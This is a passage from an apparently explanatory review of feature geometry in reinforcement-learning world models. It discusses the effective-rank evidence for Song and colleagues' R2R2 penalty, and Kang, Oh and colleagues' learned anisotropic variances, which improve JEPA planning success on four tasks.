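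Song and colleagues tracked effective rank on a humanoid running task with 20 updates per step. It fell steadily in TD7 but stayed high with R2R2. But on a humanoid standing task with one update per step, R2R2 lowered effective rank from 76.5 to 65.0. They interpret this drop as R2R2 removing redundant signals, and the higher rank at 20 updates as R2R2 preventing collapse. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the direction of a change in rank isn't enough to judge whether the change is good. They chose these two tasks because the methods differed strongly there, so the rank results may not be typical of all 11 tasks.

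The higher rank may not have caused the better scores. A robot that moves better also reaches different states, and more varied states could raise the rank of its features. The penalties may also help training in ways that effective rank doesn't measure.

Song and colleagues' explanation for one design choice is also doubtful. The usual duplication penalty subtracts each feature's mean, but R2R2 does not. They argue that subtracting it removes a constant component that matters for predicting the next state. But the usual formula subtracts the mean only inside the penalty, so the network's features can still have any mean. Without the subtraction, the penalty discourages features from both having nonzero means. The usual version does not penalize two uncorrelated features that both average 1, but R2R2 does, because their entry in $C$ is about 1.

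Leaving out the subtraction worked better on the only task with a score comparison, and it kept effective rank higher on the running task. But if effective rank was computed without centring the features, some of the difference in rank could come from a smaller mean.

### When less even features plan better

Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, changed the geometry in the opposite direction. They started from LeWM, the world model used in the SADL experiments. LeWM chooses actions by predicting the features each plan would lead to and picking the plan whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal. Its SIGReg penalty pushes the features towards equal variance in every direction.

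Equal variance can distort the distances that the planner uses. Suppose the features are a linear function of the true state, such as the positions of objects, and the states seen in training have covariance $\Sigma$. Kang and colleagues prove that, if the features are isotropic, the squared distance between a state $x$ and a goal $g$ in feature space is proportional to

$$(x - g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - g).$$

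Errors along directions that varied little in training therefore count for more.

For example, suppose a state has two coordinates with variances of 4 and 1. One plan misses the goal by 2 along the first coordinate, and another misses by 1.2 along the second. The second plan ends closer to the goal, but the isotropic features give squared distances of 1 and 1.44, so the planner picks the first plan even if it predicts both outcomes perfectly.

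Kang and colleagues learn a target variance for each feature during training. The targets must add up to the same total as before, and the largest can be at most twice the smallest. In the example, target variances of 4/3 and 2/3 change the squared distances to 1.33 and 0.96, and the planner picks the better plan.

In their linear model with little noise, training gives more variance to directions with less noise relative to their spread. This favours the right direction in the example if both coordinates have equal noise. But a direction can be easy to predict without mattering to the task, so the learned variances won't always improve planning.

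The method raised planning success, averaged over three seeds, on all four tasks. The table also shows how often each model's planning cost ranked two action sequences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Task | Success, LeWM | Success, learned variances | Correct order, LeWM | Correct order, learned variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87% | 93% | 57.5% | 64.6% |
| Reacher | 86% | 89% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
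| PushT | 96% | 97% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Cube | 74% | 79% | 53.7% | 55.3% |

This is one of the cleanest retraining experiments because only the target of the penalty changed, while the predictor's design, its loss and the planner stayed the same. Retraining could still have changed what the features contain or how accurately the model predicts them. To check this, Kang and colleagues also ranked the action sequences using the features of the states each sequence actually reached, which removes prediction error. The new features did better on three tasks but slightly worse on PushT (64.1% against 64.7%), so the small gain on PushT probably came from better predictions.

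The improvement does not mean that a low effective rank is good. With 192 features and a maximum variance ratio of 2, the target's effective rank, computed on eigenvalues, can't fall below about 181, so the change mostly affects which directions get more variance rather than how many are in use. Sun and colleagues had improved planning in the same model by making the encoder's features much more varied, but those features had nearly collapsed beforehand.

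Allowing larger differences in variance did not steadily improve planning. The best limit varied between tasks, although Kang and colleagues trained only one network for each of the other limits.
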